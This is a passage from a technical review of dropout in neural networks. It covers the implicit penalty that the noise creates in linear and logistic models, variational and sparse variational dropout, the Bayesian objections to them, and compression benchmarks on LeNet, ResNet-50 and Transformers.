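| Kin8nm | 0.08 ± 0.00 | 0.07 ± 0.01 | 0.06 ± 0.00 |
| Power | 3.63 ± 0.04 | 3.49 ± 0.10 | 3.24 ± 0.07 |
| Wine | 0.60 ± 0.01 | 0.56 ± 0.01 | 0.54 ± 0.03 |
| Yacht | 0.66 ± 0.06 | 0.69 ± 0.12 | 0.60 ± 0.14 |

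The combined prior did better than dropout on six data sets, though the margins overlap on Yacht. It did much worse on Energy. These priors can constrain the weights in a way that fitting a separate variance for each weight can't, because many weights share each variance and the hyperprior limits its range. But the dropout networks lacked the residual connection, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the prior from that of the architecture.

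## The penalty that the noise creates without a prior

With α fixed, the regularisation in plain dropout must come from the noise in the expected log-likelihood. Averaging a convex loss over noisy weights gives a larger value than the loss at the weight means, and the excess acts as a penalty on θ.

### Linear regression

Suppose that a model predicts a number yₙ as Σᵢ xₙᵢθᵢ, and that training multiplies each input by its own noise ξₙᵢ ~ N(1, α). The noisy prediction has mean Σᵢ xₙᵢθᵢ and variance α Σᵢ xₙᵢ²θᵢ². The average of a squared error is the squared error of the mean plus the variance, so

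E (yₙ − Σᵢ xₙᵢξₙᵢθᵢ)² = (yₙ − Σᵢ xₙᵢθᵢ)² + α Σᵢ xₙᵢ²θᵢ².

Let X be the matrix with one row per example. Adding up the examples gives

‖y − Xθ‖² + α Σᵢ (XᵀX)ᵢᵢ θᵢ²,

where (XᵀX)ᵢᵢ is the sum of squares of input i over the training set. Srivastava and colleagues derived this penalty for Bernoulli noise. The derivation uses only the mean and variance of the noise, so Gaussian noise with the same α gives the same penalty, as *The Flip Side of the Reweighted Coin* (2021) also notes. The minimum satisfies

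(XᵀX + α diag(XᵀX)) θ = Xᵀy.

Ridge regression, which is weight decay for a linear model, uses the penalty λ Σ θᵢ² instead. The two penalties differ clearly when the inputs have different scales. Suppose two inputs are uncorrelated, with XᵀX = diag(100, 1), and both least-squares weights are 1. With α = 0.25, the noise penalty gives 125θ₁ = 100 and 1.25θ₂ = 1, so both weights shrink to 0.8. Ridge regression with λ = 1 gives 100/101 and 1/2. The last row of the table adds an input with a sum of squares of 10,000.

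| Sum of squares of the input | Least squares | Noise, α = 0.25 | Ridge, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9999 |

The penalty shrinks both weights by the same proportion. Its coefficient is 25 for the first weight and 0.25 for the second, but the data also constrain the first weight 100 times as strongly. Srivastava and colleagues remark that the penalty squeezes the weight of an input more if the input varies a lot, which holds for the coefficient but not for the relative shrinkage. Because the relative shrinkage doesn't depend on an input's scale, changing the unit of an input from metres to centimetres doesn't change the predictions of the dropout model, though it does change those of ridge regression.

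The penalty shrinks an effect less when several correlated inputs share it. If two inputs are identical and the least-squares fit requires their weights to add up to 1, any split between them fits equally well. The noise penalty makes the split even, and each weight solves 2.25θ = 1, which gives 0.444. The two weights then add up to 0.889, compared with 0.8 for a single input, because the two noise values partly cancel. With k identical inputs the sum is 1/(1 + α/k), or 0.9975 for 100 inputs. The penalty thus favours spreading an effect over many inputs, and it hardly shrinks the effect when many inputs are redundant.

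### Why the penalty is not a prior

For any one data set, the noise penalty matches the penalty from a Gaussian prior. If the outputs have Gaussian errors with variance 1, the matching prior variance for weight i is 1/(α(XᵀX)ᵢᵢ), which is 0.04 for the first input's weight in the example and 4 for the second's. But a prior must be fixed before the data arrive, and these variances depend on the inputs. They also shrink as examples accumulate, so ten times as much data of the same kind would reduce them to 0.004 and 0.4.

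A true prior loses influence as the data grow, as the ridge column of the table shows. The noise penalty, however, grows in proportion to the data, so the weight stays at 0.8 however many examples there are. *Dropout Regularization Versus ℓ2-Penalization in the Linear Model* (Clara, Langer and Schmidt-Hieber, 2024) gives a similar case in which the dropout estimate never converges to the true weights. Multiplying every weight by 1 + α would remove the bias if the inputs were uncorrelated, but with two identical inputs the right factor would be 1 + α/2. Clara and colleagues show that in general the factor depends on the correlations among the inputs.

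The derivation describes the average loss, but each training step uses one random draw of the noise. For linear regression with a fixed learning rate, Clara and colleagues prove that the weights therefore keep fluctuating around the minimum of the average loss. Averaging the weights over the training steps removes these fluctuations. They also show that a variant that computes the gradient of the full model, then updates only a random subset of the weights, converges to the ordinary least-squares solution. The shrinkage therefore comes from the noise in the predictions, and randomness in the updates alone does not produce it.

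### Logistic regression

For a classifier with two classes, let zₙ = Σᵢ xₙᵢθᵢ be the score of example n and yₙ its label, 0 or 1. The loss is log(1 + e^zₙ) − yₙzₙ. Noise leaves the second part unchanged on average, so the penalty is the increase in the first part:

Σₙ [ E log(1 + e^z̃ₙ) − log(1 + e^zₙ) ],

where z̃ₙ is the noisy score. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, point out that no labels appear in this formula. They used unlabelled documents to estimate the penalty more accurately, which consistently improved dropout training on text classification.

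A second-order Taylor expansion makes the penalty easier to read. With πₙ for the predicted probability of class 1, it is approximately

(α/2) Σₙ πₙ(1 − πₙ) Σᵢ xₙᵢ²θᵢ².

The factor πₙ(1 − πₙ) is largest at πₙ = ½ and approaches zero for confident predictions. A weight is therefore penalized only on examples where its input is nonzero and the prediction is uncertain. If an input is rare but makes the prediction confident whenever it occurs, such as a word that clearly indicates a document's class, its weight can be large with little penalty. Weight decay would penalize that weight as much as any other of the same size.

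Wager and colleagues tested this with simulated data that had 50 useful inputs, each active 4% of the time, and 1,000 useless inputs that were always active. They trained on 75 examples with either dropout or an L2 penalty, tuned both methods optimally and averaged the results over 100 runs. On test examples with an active useful input, accuracy was 73% with dropout and 66% with the L2 penalty. Over all test examples, it was 55% and 53%. They had designed the data to suit dropout, so the result confirms the mechanism but doesn't show how often real data have this structure.

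They found the expansion generally accurate, but too high for predictions near ½ and too low for confident ones. The underestimate can be large. The table shows the penalty for a single example with one input x = 1 and α = 0.25.

| Weight θ | Predicted probability | Exact penalty | Second-order penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.024 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.056 | 0.052 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.068 | 0.035 |
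| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.060 | 0.003 |

The exact penalty also falls slightly as θ rises from 4 to 8, whereas a Gaussian prior's penalty would quadruple. *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout* (2014) proves for linear classifiers that the dropout penalty can decrease as a weight grows, be non-convex and remain bounded. Under Bernoulli noise with a dropout rate of 0.2, the penalty in this example never exceeds 0.2·log 2, or 0.14. Gaussian noise reverses the sign of the input in about 2% of draws, and a large weight increases the loss on those draws, so the penalty eventually grows by about 0.004 per unit of θ.

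This difference matters when the data are easy to classify. If the only training example is x = 1 with label 1, maximum likelihood sends θ to infinity. Bernoulli dropout does too, because its average loss keeps falling as θ grows. Gaussian dropout with α = 0.25 gives about θ = 8, and a Gaussian prior with variance 1 and no noise gives θ = 0.40. Gaussian noise alone keeps the weight finite here, but it allows a predicted probability of 0.9997 for label 1 from one example.

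### Networks and the second-order expansion

The same expansion applies to any smooth loss L(θ). With independent noise on each weight, the average loss is approximately

L(θ) + (α/2) Σⱼ θⱼ² ∂²L/∂θⱼ².

The second derivative measures how sharply the loss curves along weight j. For linear regression it equals 2(XᵀX)ⱼⱼ, and the formula reproduces the exact penalty. In a network, the formula penalises a large weight only if the loss is sensitive to that weight. Shared noise also adds mixed derivatives for pairs of weights that leave the same unit, because those weights change together.

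The penalty remains exact at any noise level in one case, when noise multiplies only the last hidden layer and the loss is a squared error. The network is then a linear regression on its activations hₙⱼ, and the penalty is α Σⱼ θⱼ² Σₙ hₙⱼ². Unlike the inputs of a regression, these activations are trained, so the network can lower the penalty by spreading a prediction over several units, as with the identical inputs. Halving the activations and doubling the outgoing weights would change neither the predictions nor the penalty.

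The expansion becomes less accurate in several ways when the noise isn't small:

- **Depth.** Suppose that a chain of ℓ layers has one unit each and multiplies its signal by a weight and a noise value at every layer. The exact penalty for a squared error is the squared output times (1 + α)^ℓ − 1, whereas the expansion gives ℓα. At α = 0.25 these are 0.56 and 0.5 for two layers, but 8.3 and 2.5 for ten. Wide layers average out some of the noise, which makes the discrepancy smaller.
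- **Kinks.** A unit that replaces negative numbers by zero has no curvature except at zero. If its input has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, its average output is 0.70, but the expansion around 0.5 leaves it at 0.5.
- **Negative curvature.** Away from a minimum, the loss of a network can curve downwards along a weight. The second-order term then rewards a larger weight.

The average loss also doesn't capture everything that dropout does. In *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020) used controlled experiments to separate the change in the average loss from a second effect, which comes from the randomness of the updates and resembles that of small minibatches. They derived a formula for each effect in terms of derivatives of the model and the loss, and found that the two formulas could replace dropout in practice.

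### Weak noise and the choice among perfect fits

A network with more weights than it needs can fit its training data perfectly in many ways. Gradient descent without noise stops at the first perfect fit it reaches. Shalova, Schlichting and Peletier (2024), in *Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection*, proved what happens with noise when both the learning rate and the noise are very small. Training first moves to the set of perfect fits, which takes on the order of 1/(learning rate) steps. It then drifts slowly along that set in the direction that reduces

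½ Σⱼ θⱼ² ∂²L/∂θⱼ²,

on a time scale of 1/(learning rate × α) steps. With a learning rate and α of 0.01 each, the two time scales are 100 and 10,000 steps.

A network with two identical inputs illustrates the drift. Any pair of weights that adds up to 1 fits perfectly. Without noise, a network that starts at (1, 0) stays there. Weak noise moves it gradually to (0.5, 0.5), the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squares. The earlier solution, in which each weight is 1/(2 + α), also approaches this pair as α goes to zero.

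For Bernoulli noise on the weights, the penalty at a perfect fit is instead the sum, over all weights, of the loss that would result from deleting that weight alone. Training therefore drifts towards fits in which deleting any single weight adds little loss. Shalova and colleagues also analysed minibatch sampling that includes each example at random with a fixed probability, and found no such drift on the time scales they studied. At a perfect fit every example has zero gradient, so it doesn't matter which ones are in the batch.

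The theorem is the most rigorous support for the claim that Gaussian noise regularises a network without a prior. But it assumes a smooth loss and vanishing noise, while in practice α is often between 0.25 and 1. It also doesn't show whether the solution that the noise selects generalises better. Shalova and colleagues point out that the penalty resembles *relative flatness*, a measure of how little the loss reacts to relative changes in the weights, for which others have proved generalisation guarantees.

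### How much noise is best when labels are noisy

Linear regression shows when shrinkage helps. Suppose that one input has a sum of squares S, the true weight is θ*, and random errors of variance ν affect the labels. Dropout divides the least-squares estimate by 1 + α, which adds bias and reduces variance. The expected squared error of the weight is

(α²θ*² + ν/S) / (1 + α)²,

and its minimum is at α = ν/(Sθ*²). With S = 100 and θ* = 1, the best α is 0.01 if ν = 1 and 0.25 only if ν = 25. More noise is thus better when labels are noisier, and less is better when there is more data. A single α for all inputs is a compromise. With S = 100 for one input and S = 1 for another, the best values would be 0.01 and 1, whereas ridge regression with λ = 1 would be optimal for both.

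Mori and Mignacco (2025), in *Analytic theory of dropout regularization*, reached the same conclusion about label noise for a network with one hidden layer, trained without weight decay or any other prior. In their teacher–student model, a fixed teacher network labels random inputs with some added error, and a student network learns from these examples. In the limit of very many inputs, a small set of differential equations describes the student's training exactly, and simulations with 50,000 inputs agreed with the equations.

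They obtained a formula for the best dropout rate at the start of training. For a student with two hidden units, a teacher with one and a learning rate of 1, the formula gives a rate of 0.09 with no label noise, 0.51 when the label noise has variance 0.5, and 0.66 when it has variance 1. The corresponding values of α are about 0.10, 1.1 and 1.9. The teacher's output has variance ⅓, so the last two cases have more noise than signal.

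Each of the student's two hidden units learns a mixture of the teacher's signal and a random component from noisy examples. If both units always train on the same examples, their random components are similar and add up in the output. Dropout trains the units together only part of the time, so the random components are less correlated and partly cancel, which is a different mechanism from shrinkage. With dropout, each unit also receives fewer updates and learns less of the signal, so the best dropout rate balances the two effects.

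Dropout is not always needed in this model. When Mori and Mignacco optimised the learning rate together with the dropout rate for the early phase, the best dropout rate was zero. With a fixed learning rate of 0.1 instead of 1, dropout helps the same small student early on only if the variance of the label noise is above 2.5, more than seven times that of the signal. Some of the benefit of dropout therefore comes from correcting for a learning rate that is too high. Later in training, the error reaches a plateau on which every hidden unit has learned the same mixture of the teacher's units. For a small learning rate and a student with many hidden units, the best dropout rate on this plateau is 1/12, and the gain is modest. Too much dropout keeps the student on the plateau permanently, so its units never specialise, though this can still be the better outcome when the labels are very noisy.

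The theory covers Bernoulli noise. Label noise can mislead the student, but the student can't memorise a training set because every training step uses a fresh example. Dropout was designed to prevent the kind of overfitting that comes from memorisation.

### Limits on information

Another way to explain generalisation is to measure how much the trained weights reveal about the training data. The measure is mutual information, which is the amount that knowing one random quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and a low value guarantees a small gap between training error and test error. He, Yu and Goldfeld (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, prove a bound of this type in which dropout multiplies the information term about the inputs by

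1 − p^d

for each layer, where p is the dropout rate and d is the number of units. The factor is below 1, so every dropout layer tightens the bound. They conclude that this fits the intuition that randomness improves generalisation.

This is weak evidence because the factor is so close to 1. It reflects the chance that dropout removes all the units of a layer at once. At p = 0.5 and a width of 10, the factor is 0.999, and a hundred such layers would reduce the information term by only 9%. At a width of 1,000, the factor differs from 1 by about 10⁻³⁰¹. Noise may also reduce the information that the weights contain. He and colleagues show that a bound on that information falls to zero as the dropout rate on the inputs approaches 1, but they don't calculate the bound for a realistic network. Their results cover Bernoulli noise on activations or weights and additive Gaussian noise. The factor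 does not carry over to Gaussian dropout, because multiplicative Gaussian noise never erases a layer.

Rey and Mnih (2021), in *Gaussian dropout as an information bottleneck layer*, instead consider the information that passes through a layer. An information bottleneck layer adds noise to its inputs to limit how much of them the rest of the network can recover. The standard version, the deep variational information bottleneck, needs a penalty in the loss that bounds the mutual information between the layer's inputs and outputs. Rey and Mnih show that Gaussian dropout limits this information without an additional term in the loss.

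Suppose that an activation varies across examples as a Gaussian with variance 1, and a layer adds independent noise of variance 0.25. The mutual information between the clean and the noisy activation is ½ log(1 + 1/0.25), or about 0.80 nats. If the network multiplies the activation by 10, the noise stays the same size and the information rises to about 3.0 nats. Training can keep scaling up the activation until the noise is negligible, unless the loss includes a penalty against this. Multiplicative noise grows with the activation, so the same scaling leaves the information unchanged.

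This removes the need for a penalty on scale, but it does not cap the information. For noise N(1, α), comparing the noisy activation with the best-fitting Gaussian of mean zero gives the upper bound

½ log(1 + 1/α) + ½ (log E a² − E log a²)

on the mutual information, where the averages are over examples. The first term is 0.80 nats at α = 0.25. The second is zero if the activation a always has the same magnitude and grows without limit as its magnitude varies over a wider range. A network could therefore transmit more by using activations such as 1, 100 and 10,000, which noise of this size rarely confuses. The noise limits relative precision, as it does for the weights under the log-uniform prior, and something else must limit the range.

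Rey and Mnih compared the two methods in a variational autoencoder, a generative model that describes each image by a set of hidden variables. Its decoder generated images pixel by pixel and was powerful enough to work without those variables, so the bottleneck was meant to make it use them. Their result is evidence that multiplicative noise can replace an information penalty, but it doesn't show whether a classifier trained this way generalises better.

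*Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (2023) provides some evidence from classification. It estimated the mutual information for a layer of LeNet, a small convolutional network, trained with Gaussian dropout. The estimates clearly showed compression, a phase of training in which the layer retains progressively less information about its input. A common but cruder method, which sorts activations into bins, did not show compression for the same layer. The result therefore depends on the estimation method. Compression alone also does not establish that the noise improved generalisation.

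## Learning the noise level, where the prior term is needed

The best noise level depends on the label noise and the amount of data, so any α chosen in advance is partly a guess. The usual approach is to train several networks at different dropout rates and compare them on held-out data. This takes a lot of compute for one rate and is infeasible for a separate rate per weight. Variational dropout learns α by gradient descent, together with θ. Gaussian dropout can omit the prior term because α is fixed and the term doesn't depend on θ. The term does depend on α, so it is needed when α is learned.

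### Two opposite pulls on α

The expected log-likelihood is generally highest with no noise, because an average over noisy weights can't exceed the log-likelihood at the best single setting of the weights. Maximising this term alone over θ and α therefore gives α = 0, which is ordinary maximum likelihood. Gradient descent can increase α for part of training, since noise lowers the average loss wherever the loss curves downwards, but close to a minimum more noise worsens the fit.

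The prior term rewards noise. For the log-uniform prior it is

KL = E log|ε| − ½ log α + constant, with ε ~ N(1, α).

The awkward part is E log|ε|, which has no elementary formula. Kingma and colleagues computed it numerically and fitted a polynomial:

−KL ≈ ½ log α + 1.161α − 1.502α² + 0.586α³ + constant, for α ≤ 1.

They also kept α at or below 1 during training, which corresponds to a dropout rate of at most 0.5, because at large α the gradients were so erratic that training got stuck in poor local optima. The polynomial also fails at large α. It puts −KL at α = 10 about 449 nats above its value at α = 1, whereas the true −KL never rises more than 0.43 nats above its value at α = 1.

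Molchanov and colleagues wanted the whole range of α and built a formula from its two ends. As α shrinks to zero, −KL behaves like ½ log α, and as α grows it levels off. The expression −½ log(1 + 1/α) does both. They estimated the true curve from 10 million noise samples, saw that the remainder looked like a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve), and fitted one:

−KL ≈ 0.636·S(1.873 + 1.487 log α) − ½ log(1 + 1/α) − 0.636, where S(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

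The error is below 0.009 at every α. The logarithm in the middle is exactly the prior term we get by fitting a Gaussian prior's variance to each weight, so the prior terms for the two priors differ only in the sigmoid.

Training needs only the slope of the prior term, and Hron and colleagues found that exactly. With u = θ²/(2σ²) = 1/(2α), where σ² is the variance of q,

dKL/du = D(√u)/√u, where D(x) = e^(−x²) ∫₀ˣ e^(t²) dt.

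D is the Dawson integral, which standard numerical libraries provide. The slope is positive for every u, so the prior term falls as α grows, and no finite noise level minimises it. The table lists the prior term per weight, with the constant chosen so that the term tends to zero as α goes to infinity.

| Noise level α | Log-uniform prior | Gaussian prior fitted to each weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.93 | 2.31 |
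| 0.25 | 1.16 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The prior term penalizes a precise weight heavily and a very noisy one hardly at all, so a weight stays precise only if its precision improves the fit by more than it increases the penalty.

### One weight measured a hundred times

The balance is easy to compute for a single unknown number w, measured N times with Gaussian errors of variance 1. Under a flat prior the true posterior is N(ȳ, 1/N), where ȳ is the average of the measurements, so with N = 100 and ȳ = 1 it has mean 1 and variance 0.01.

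For the dropout posterior N(θ, αθ²), the expected log-likelihood is, up to a constant,

−(N/2) [ (ȳ − θ)² + αθ² ].

N only multiplies the whole expression, so at fixed α the best θ is ȳ/(1 + α) for any amount of data. With α = 0.25 and ȳ = 1, this gives a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 0.16, sixteen times the true posterior variance of 0.01. After 10,000 measurements the true variance is 0.0001, but the dropout variance is still 0.16.

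Now let training choose α as well, and subtract the prior term ½ log(1 + 1/α). Setting both derivatives to zero gives

θ = ȳ − 1/(Nȳ) and α = 1/(Nȳ² − 1).

For N = 100 and ȳ = 1, the mean is 0.99, α is about 0.01 and the variance is 0.0099, very close to the true posterior. Without the prior term, training would have collapsed q to a single point, with θ = 1 and α = 0. The balance between the likelihood and the prior term now depends on N, because only the likelihood grows with N.

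The formulas make sense only if Nȳ² exceeds 1, so the average must be more than one standard error, 1/√N, from zero. The table shows what happens as the average approaches that limit, again with N = 100.

| Average ȳ | Learned α | Mean θ | Standard deviation of q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.099 |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.087 |
| 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.083 | 0.075 |
| 0.11 | 4.8 | 0.019 | 0.042 |
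| 0.1 | infinite | 0 | 0 |

At ȳ = 0.1 the improvement in fit is too small to justify any precision in the weight, so α goes to infinity and the weight goes to zero. This is how variational dropout removes weights. Exact automatic relevance determination (ARD) gives the same rule, because the true posterior here is Gaussian and a q with a free α can match it. The log-uniform prior gives the same threshold but shrinks the remaining weights more. At ȳ = 0.2 it gives θ ≈ 0.12 instead of 0.15.

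Removing a weight also discards the real uncertainty about its value. Under the flat prior, an average of 0.1 leaves w uncertain by 0.1 in either direction, but the learned q sets w to exactly zero, with no spread. Learning α therefore corrects the uncertainty for weights that the data determine well, but wrongly removes it for weights that the data barely constrain.

Learning α also reverses how an effect is distributed over redundant inputs, concentrating it in a few weights instead of spreading it over many. Suppose two identical inputs each have a weight and the measurements constrain only the sum. At a fixed α, the noise penalty splits the effect evenly between them. With learned α, every surviving weight adds its own prior term. In the example with ȳ = 1, the variational lower bound is about 1.4 nats higher with one weight of 0.99 and one of zero than with two weights of 0.49.

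Kingma and colleagues reported the first experiments with learned noise, with α capped at 1. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the versions with learned α did at least as well as their fixed-rate counterparts at every network size. The gap was widest for small networks, which underfit badly with fixed dropout. Training produced far lower dropout rates in small networks than in large ones, which fits the calculation, since a small network needs most of its weights.

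### Dropout uncertainty and the true posterior

The constant variance of 0.16 illustrates a general objection. According to *Pushing the bounds of dropout* (2018), Ian Osband objected in 2016 that the posterior in variational dropout does not concentrate as data accumulate, which is odd for a Bayesian method. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer stated the objection as a lemma in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). For any network, loss and fixed dropout rate, if training minimizes the average loss plus a penalty, copying the data set any number of times does not change the average, so the trained network and its distribution of noisy predictions stay the same. Osband and colleagues call the lemma somewhat contrived because real data are not copies, but the one-weight example shows the same failure with fresh measurements.

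They were concerned with agents that learn by trial and error. Thompson sampling, a common strategy, picks each action with the probability that it is the best one. Suppose that w is the average reward of an action and that another action always gives a reward of 0.5. With the dropout posterior N(0.8, 0.16), a random draw falls below 0.5 about 23% of the time, so the agent would keep taking the worse action that often, however long it had been learning. With the true posterior after 100 measurements, it would do so less than once in a million turns.

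A weight decay term doesn't solve this, because the noise stays at the same fraction of θ. The dropout rate has to respond to the data. *Concrete Dropout* (2017) does this for Bernoulli noise by replacing the coin flip with a smooth approximation, so that gradient descent can adjust the rate. Its prior term includes the entropy of the coin flip, which is highest at a rate of 0.5. The pull towards 0.5 is stronger in larger models, while more data moves the rate towards zero. Osband and colleagues accept that this improves the approximation in the limit of unlimited data, but note that it doesn't guarantee how fast the approximation improves.

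*Pushing the bounds of dropout* takes the opposite approach. Like Nalisnick and colleagues, it treats the noise as part of the model instead of as a posterior, so there is no reason to expect the scatter of the weights to shrink. The paper also warns that a more flexible q could ruin the regularising effect that makes dropout useful, so a better approximation to the posterior need not give a better network.

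People mostly estimate uncertainty from dropout with Monte Carlo dropout, Gal and Ghahramani's method. It leaves the noise on at test time, runs the network many times on the same input and uses the spread of the outputs as the uncertainty. They reported considerable improvements in predictive log-likelihood and error over the methods of the time. These scores mostly measure how good the predictions are where training data are plentiful.

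Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, looked at the places without data. They generated 15, 50 or 150 points from a known wavy curve, left a gap in the middle, and fitted three models:

- a Gaussian process, whose posterior has an exact formula;
- a Bayesian neural network, whose weights they sampled with a Markov chain method;
- a network with two hidden layers of 32 units and a Bernoulli dropout rate of 0.15.

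The Gaussian process and the sampled network gave wide intervals in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, and narrow ones near the points. The dropout network's intervals had about the same width everywhere. A two-dimensional test gave the same result. The dropout network, trained on 10,000 points around a hole, made large errors inside the hole with no increase in reported variance.

The results also depended on the random starting weights. Over 100 seeds, the mean squared error of the dropout network averaged 0.384 with a standard deviation of 0.156. Pooling the predictions of networks from several seeds produced intervals that did widen away from the data, but this required training several networks. The width came from disagreement between the networks, and the intervals looked even more Bayesian when Djupskås and colleagues trained without dropout.

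These are small problems, and the comparison isn't fully controlled, since the dropout network and the sampled network used different nonlinearities. Djupskås and colleagues ask for more experiments before anyone rejects the method. Learning α would not necessarily close the gap. In networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, neither Bernoulli dropout nor any set of independent Gaussian weights can produce high uncertainty between two regions of low uncertainty. This restriction comes from the shape of q and holds at any noise level.

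### Sparse variational dropout

Molchanov and colleagues made removing weights the purpose of the method, where it had been a side effect. They gave each weight its own α and allowed α to exceed 1. Their procedure has four parts.

1. **Additive noise.** In the multiplicative form w = θ(1 + √α·ε), with ε a standard Gaussian variable, the gradient for θ carries the factor 1 + √α·ε. At α = 20 this factor has a standard deviation of 4.5, so the gradient often has the wrong sign. Writing w = θ + σε with σ² = αθ² describes the same distribution but makes the factor exactly 1. Training adjusts θ and log σ², and α is simply the ratio σ²/θ². The program still samples the outputs of each layer instead of the weights.
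2. **The prior term.** The objective includes the sigmoid fit, which holds at any α.
3. **Pretraining or warm-up.** At the start, random weights do nothing useful, so the prior term would remove many of them before they could learn anything. Molchanov and colleagues either start from a network that they have already trained in the ordinary way or multiply the prior term by a factor that stays at 0 for the first epochs and then rises to 1. A pretrained network needs 10 to 30 more epochs, and a random start takes 200.
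4. **Pruning.** After training, the program sets every weight with log α above 3 to zero. This corresponds to α above 20 and a dropout rate above 0.95. The remaining weights keep their values θ and usually need no further training.

Hron and colleagues point out that the additive and multiplicative forms of the noise aren't equivalent for the optimiser. In the multiplicative form, the prior term can reach its minimum only as α goes to infinity, whereas in the additive form it reaches the minimum at θ = 0 with any positive σ. They suggest that this difference, together with the better approximation of the prior term, may explain why Kingma and colleagues did not report the same sparsity. The form of the noise seems to be only part of the reason, however. When Molchanov and colleagues trained a network in the multiplicative form, with their own approximation and no cap on α, it also became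 sparse, though it converged more slowly and kept more weights.

### Compression and memorisation on small data sets

The table compares sparse variational dropout with three earlier methods on LeNet-5, a small convolutional network for MNIST. Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero and retrains the rest. Dynamic network surgery is a variant that can restore removed weights. Soft weight sharing pulls the weights into a few clusters, one of them at zero.

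| Method | Test error (%) | Reduction in weights |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.80 | none |
| Magnitude pruning | 0.77 | 12 times |
| Dynamic network surgery | 0.91 | 111 times |
| Soft weight sharing | 0.97 | 200 times |
| Sparse variational dropout | 0.75 | 280 times |

Sparse variational dropout lost some accuracy on a fully connected network, LeNet-300-100. It left 68 times fewer weights, but the error rose from 1.64% to 1.92%, whereas magnitude pruning reached 1.59% with 12 times fewer weights. On CIFAR-10, a larger network in the VGG style (a deep stack of small convolutional filters) kept its error of 7.3% with 48 times fewer weights. That network underfitted from a random start, so Molchanov and colleagues first trained it with Bernoulli dropout and weight decay. The final accuracy therefore depends partly on weight decay, which acts as a second, Gaussian prior that the theory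 does not include. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, they reached up to 41 times fewer weights with a moderate loss of accuracy.

Two later groups got about half the compression on LeNet-5. Kharitonov and colleagues reduced the number of weights by a factor of 136, although they pruned by the size of θ instead of by α. Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019), in *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, used the settings from the published code and removed 99.29% of the weights, a factor of about 140, with an error of 0.74%. When they lowered the threshold on log α from 3 to 2, the factor rose to 200 with nearly the same error. The exact compression therefore depends on implementation details, but both groups reproduced its order of magnitude.

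Molchanov and colleagues also repeated a well-known test of memorisation, in which a network is trained on random labels. Such labels have no pattern to learn, so a network can fit them only by memorising them. Networks with Bernoulli dropout at a rate of 0.5 on their fully connected layers fitted the random labels on MNIST and CIFAR-10. With sparse variational dropout, training removed every weight, and the network gave the same prediction for every image.

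The prior term can make removing every weight better than memorising random labels. A constant prediction over ten classes has a loss of log 10, or 2.30 nats, per label. Compared with a removed weight, a weight with α = 0.01 adds 2.93 nats to the penalty from the prior term, and one with α = 1 adds 0.43. Memorising the labels therefore raises the lower bound only if the network needs fewer than about 0.8 precise weights (α = 0.01), or about five rough ones (α = 1), per label. Molchanov and colleagues also started training from a network that had already memorised the labels. It kept them memorised, but its lower bound was below that of the network with every weight removed, so the bound ranked the two solutions sensibly even though gradient descent could not get from one to the other.

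This is the clearest case in which the prior term does something that fixed noise does not, but the networks differed in more than the prior term. The Bernoulli networks had noise on only some layers, at a rate that nobody tuned for the task, while the other networks had learned noise everywhere as well as the prior term. Molchanov and colleagues say the result may mean that their method favours generalisation, and that it needs more investigation. The same penalty also applies with real labels, where it can stop a large network from learning enough, which is why Kharitonov and colleagues had to weaken the prior term on CIFAR-10.

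### Large networks

Gale and colleagues ran the most thorough test of the method at scale, with over 4,000 experiments. They compared it with gradual magnitude pruning, random pruning and L0 regularisation, which learns random on–off gates for the weights and penalises the number that are on. The tasks were English-to-German translation with a Transformer and ImageNet image classification with ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network. They tuned every method extensively and gave each the same number of training steps.

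On the Transformer, variational dropout and L0 regularisation produced the best models at low to moderate sparsity, with variational dropout consistently the weaker of the two. At 80% sparsity and above, magnitude pruning beat variational dropout, even though magnitude pruning removed the same fraction of weights from every layer while variational dropout learned how much to remove from each.

On ResNet-50, variational dropout matched or beat magnitude pruning, and it kept accuracy above 70% with less than 4% of the weights, compared with 76.69% for the full network. Here the learned distribution of sparsity across layers did help. Variational dropout removed fewer weights from the first and last layers, which matter out of proportion to their size, whereas uniform pruning at 98% left the first layer only 188 weights. Gale and colleagues then adjusted magnitude pruning by hand in the same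 way, leaving the first layer unpruned and pruning the last to only 80%, and they trained for 1.5 times as long. Magnitude pruning then outperformed variational dropout at all but the highest sparsity levels, and its accuracy at 80% sparsity was 76.52%.

Variational dropout also used more memory and compute than magnitude pruning. It stores two numbers per weight, θ and log σ², and more than doubled the memory for ResNet-50. Training ResNet-50 took 9.75 hours on 32 accelerators, against 12.5 hours on 8 for magnitude pruning, or about three times as many accelerator-hours. The Transformer trained 1.65 times faster with magnitude pruning.

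The method was sensitive to tuning. On ResNet-50, starting every log σ² at −10 reduced accuracy, starting at −20 gave good accuracy but no sparsity, and −15 worked. Gale and colleagues also tried nine strengths of the prior term, from a hundredth to a hundred times the value that Bayes' rule prescribes. Such a search is consistent with the view of Hron and colleagues, who treat the method as penalised maximum likelihood. It also makes the method less convenient than promised, because people who hoped to avoid tuning dropout rates must now tune the prior term, its schedule and the initial noise.

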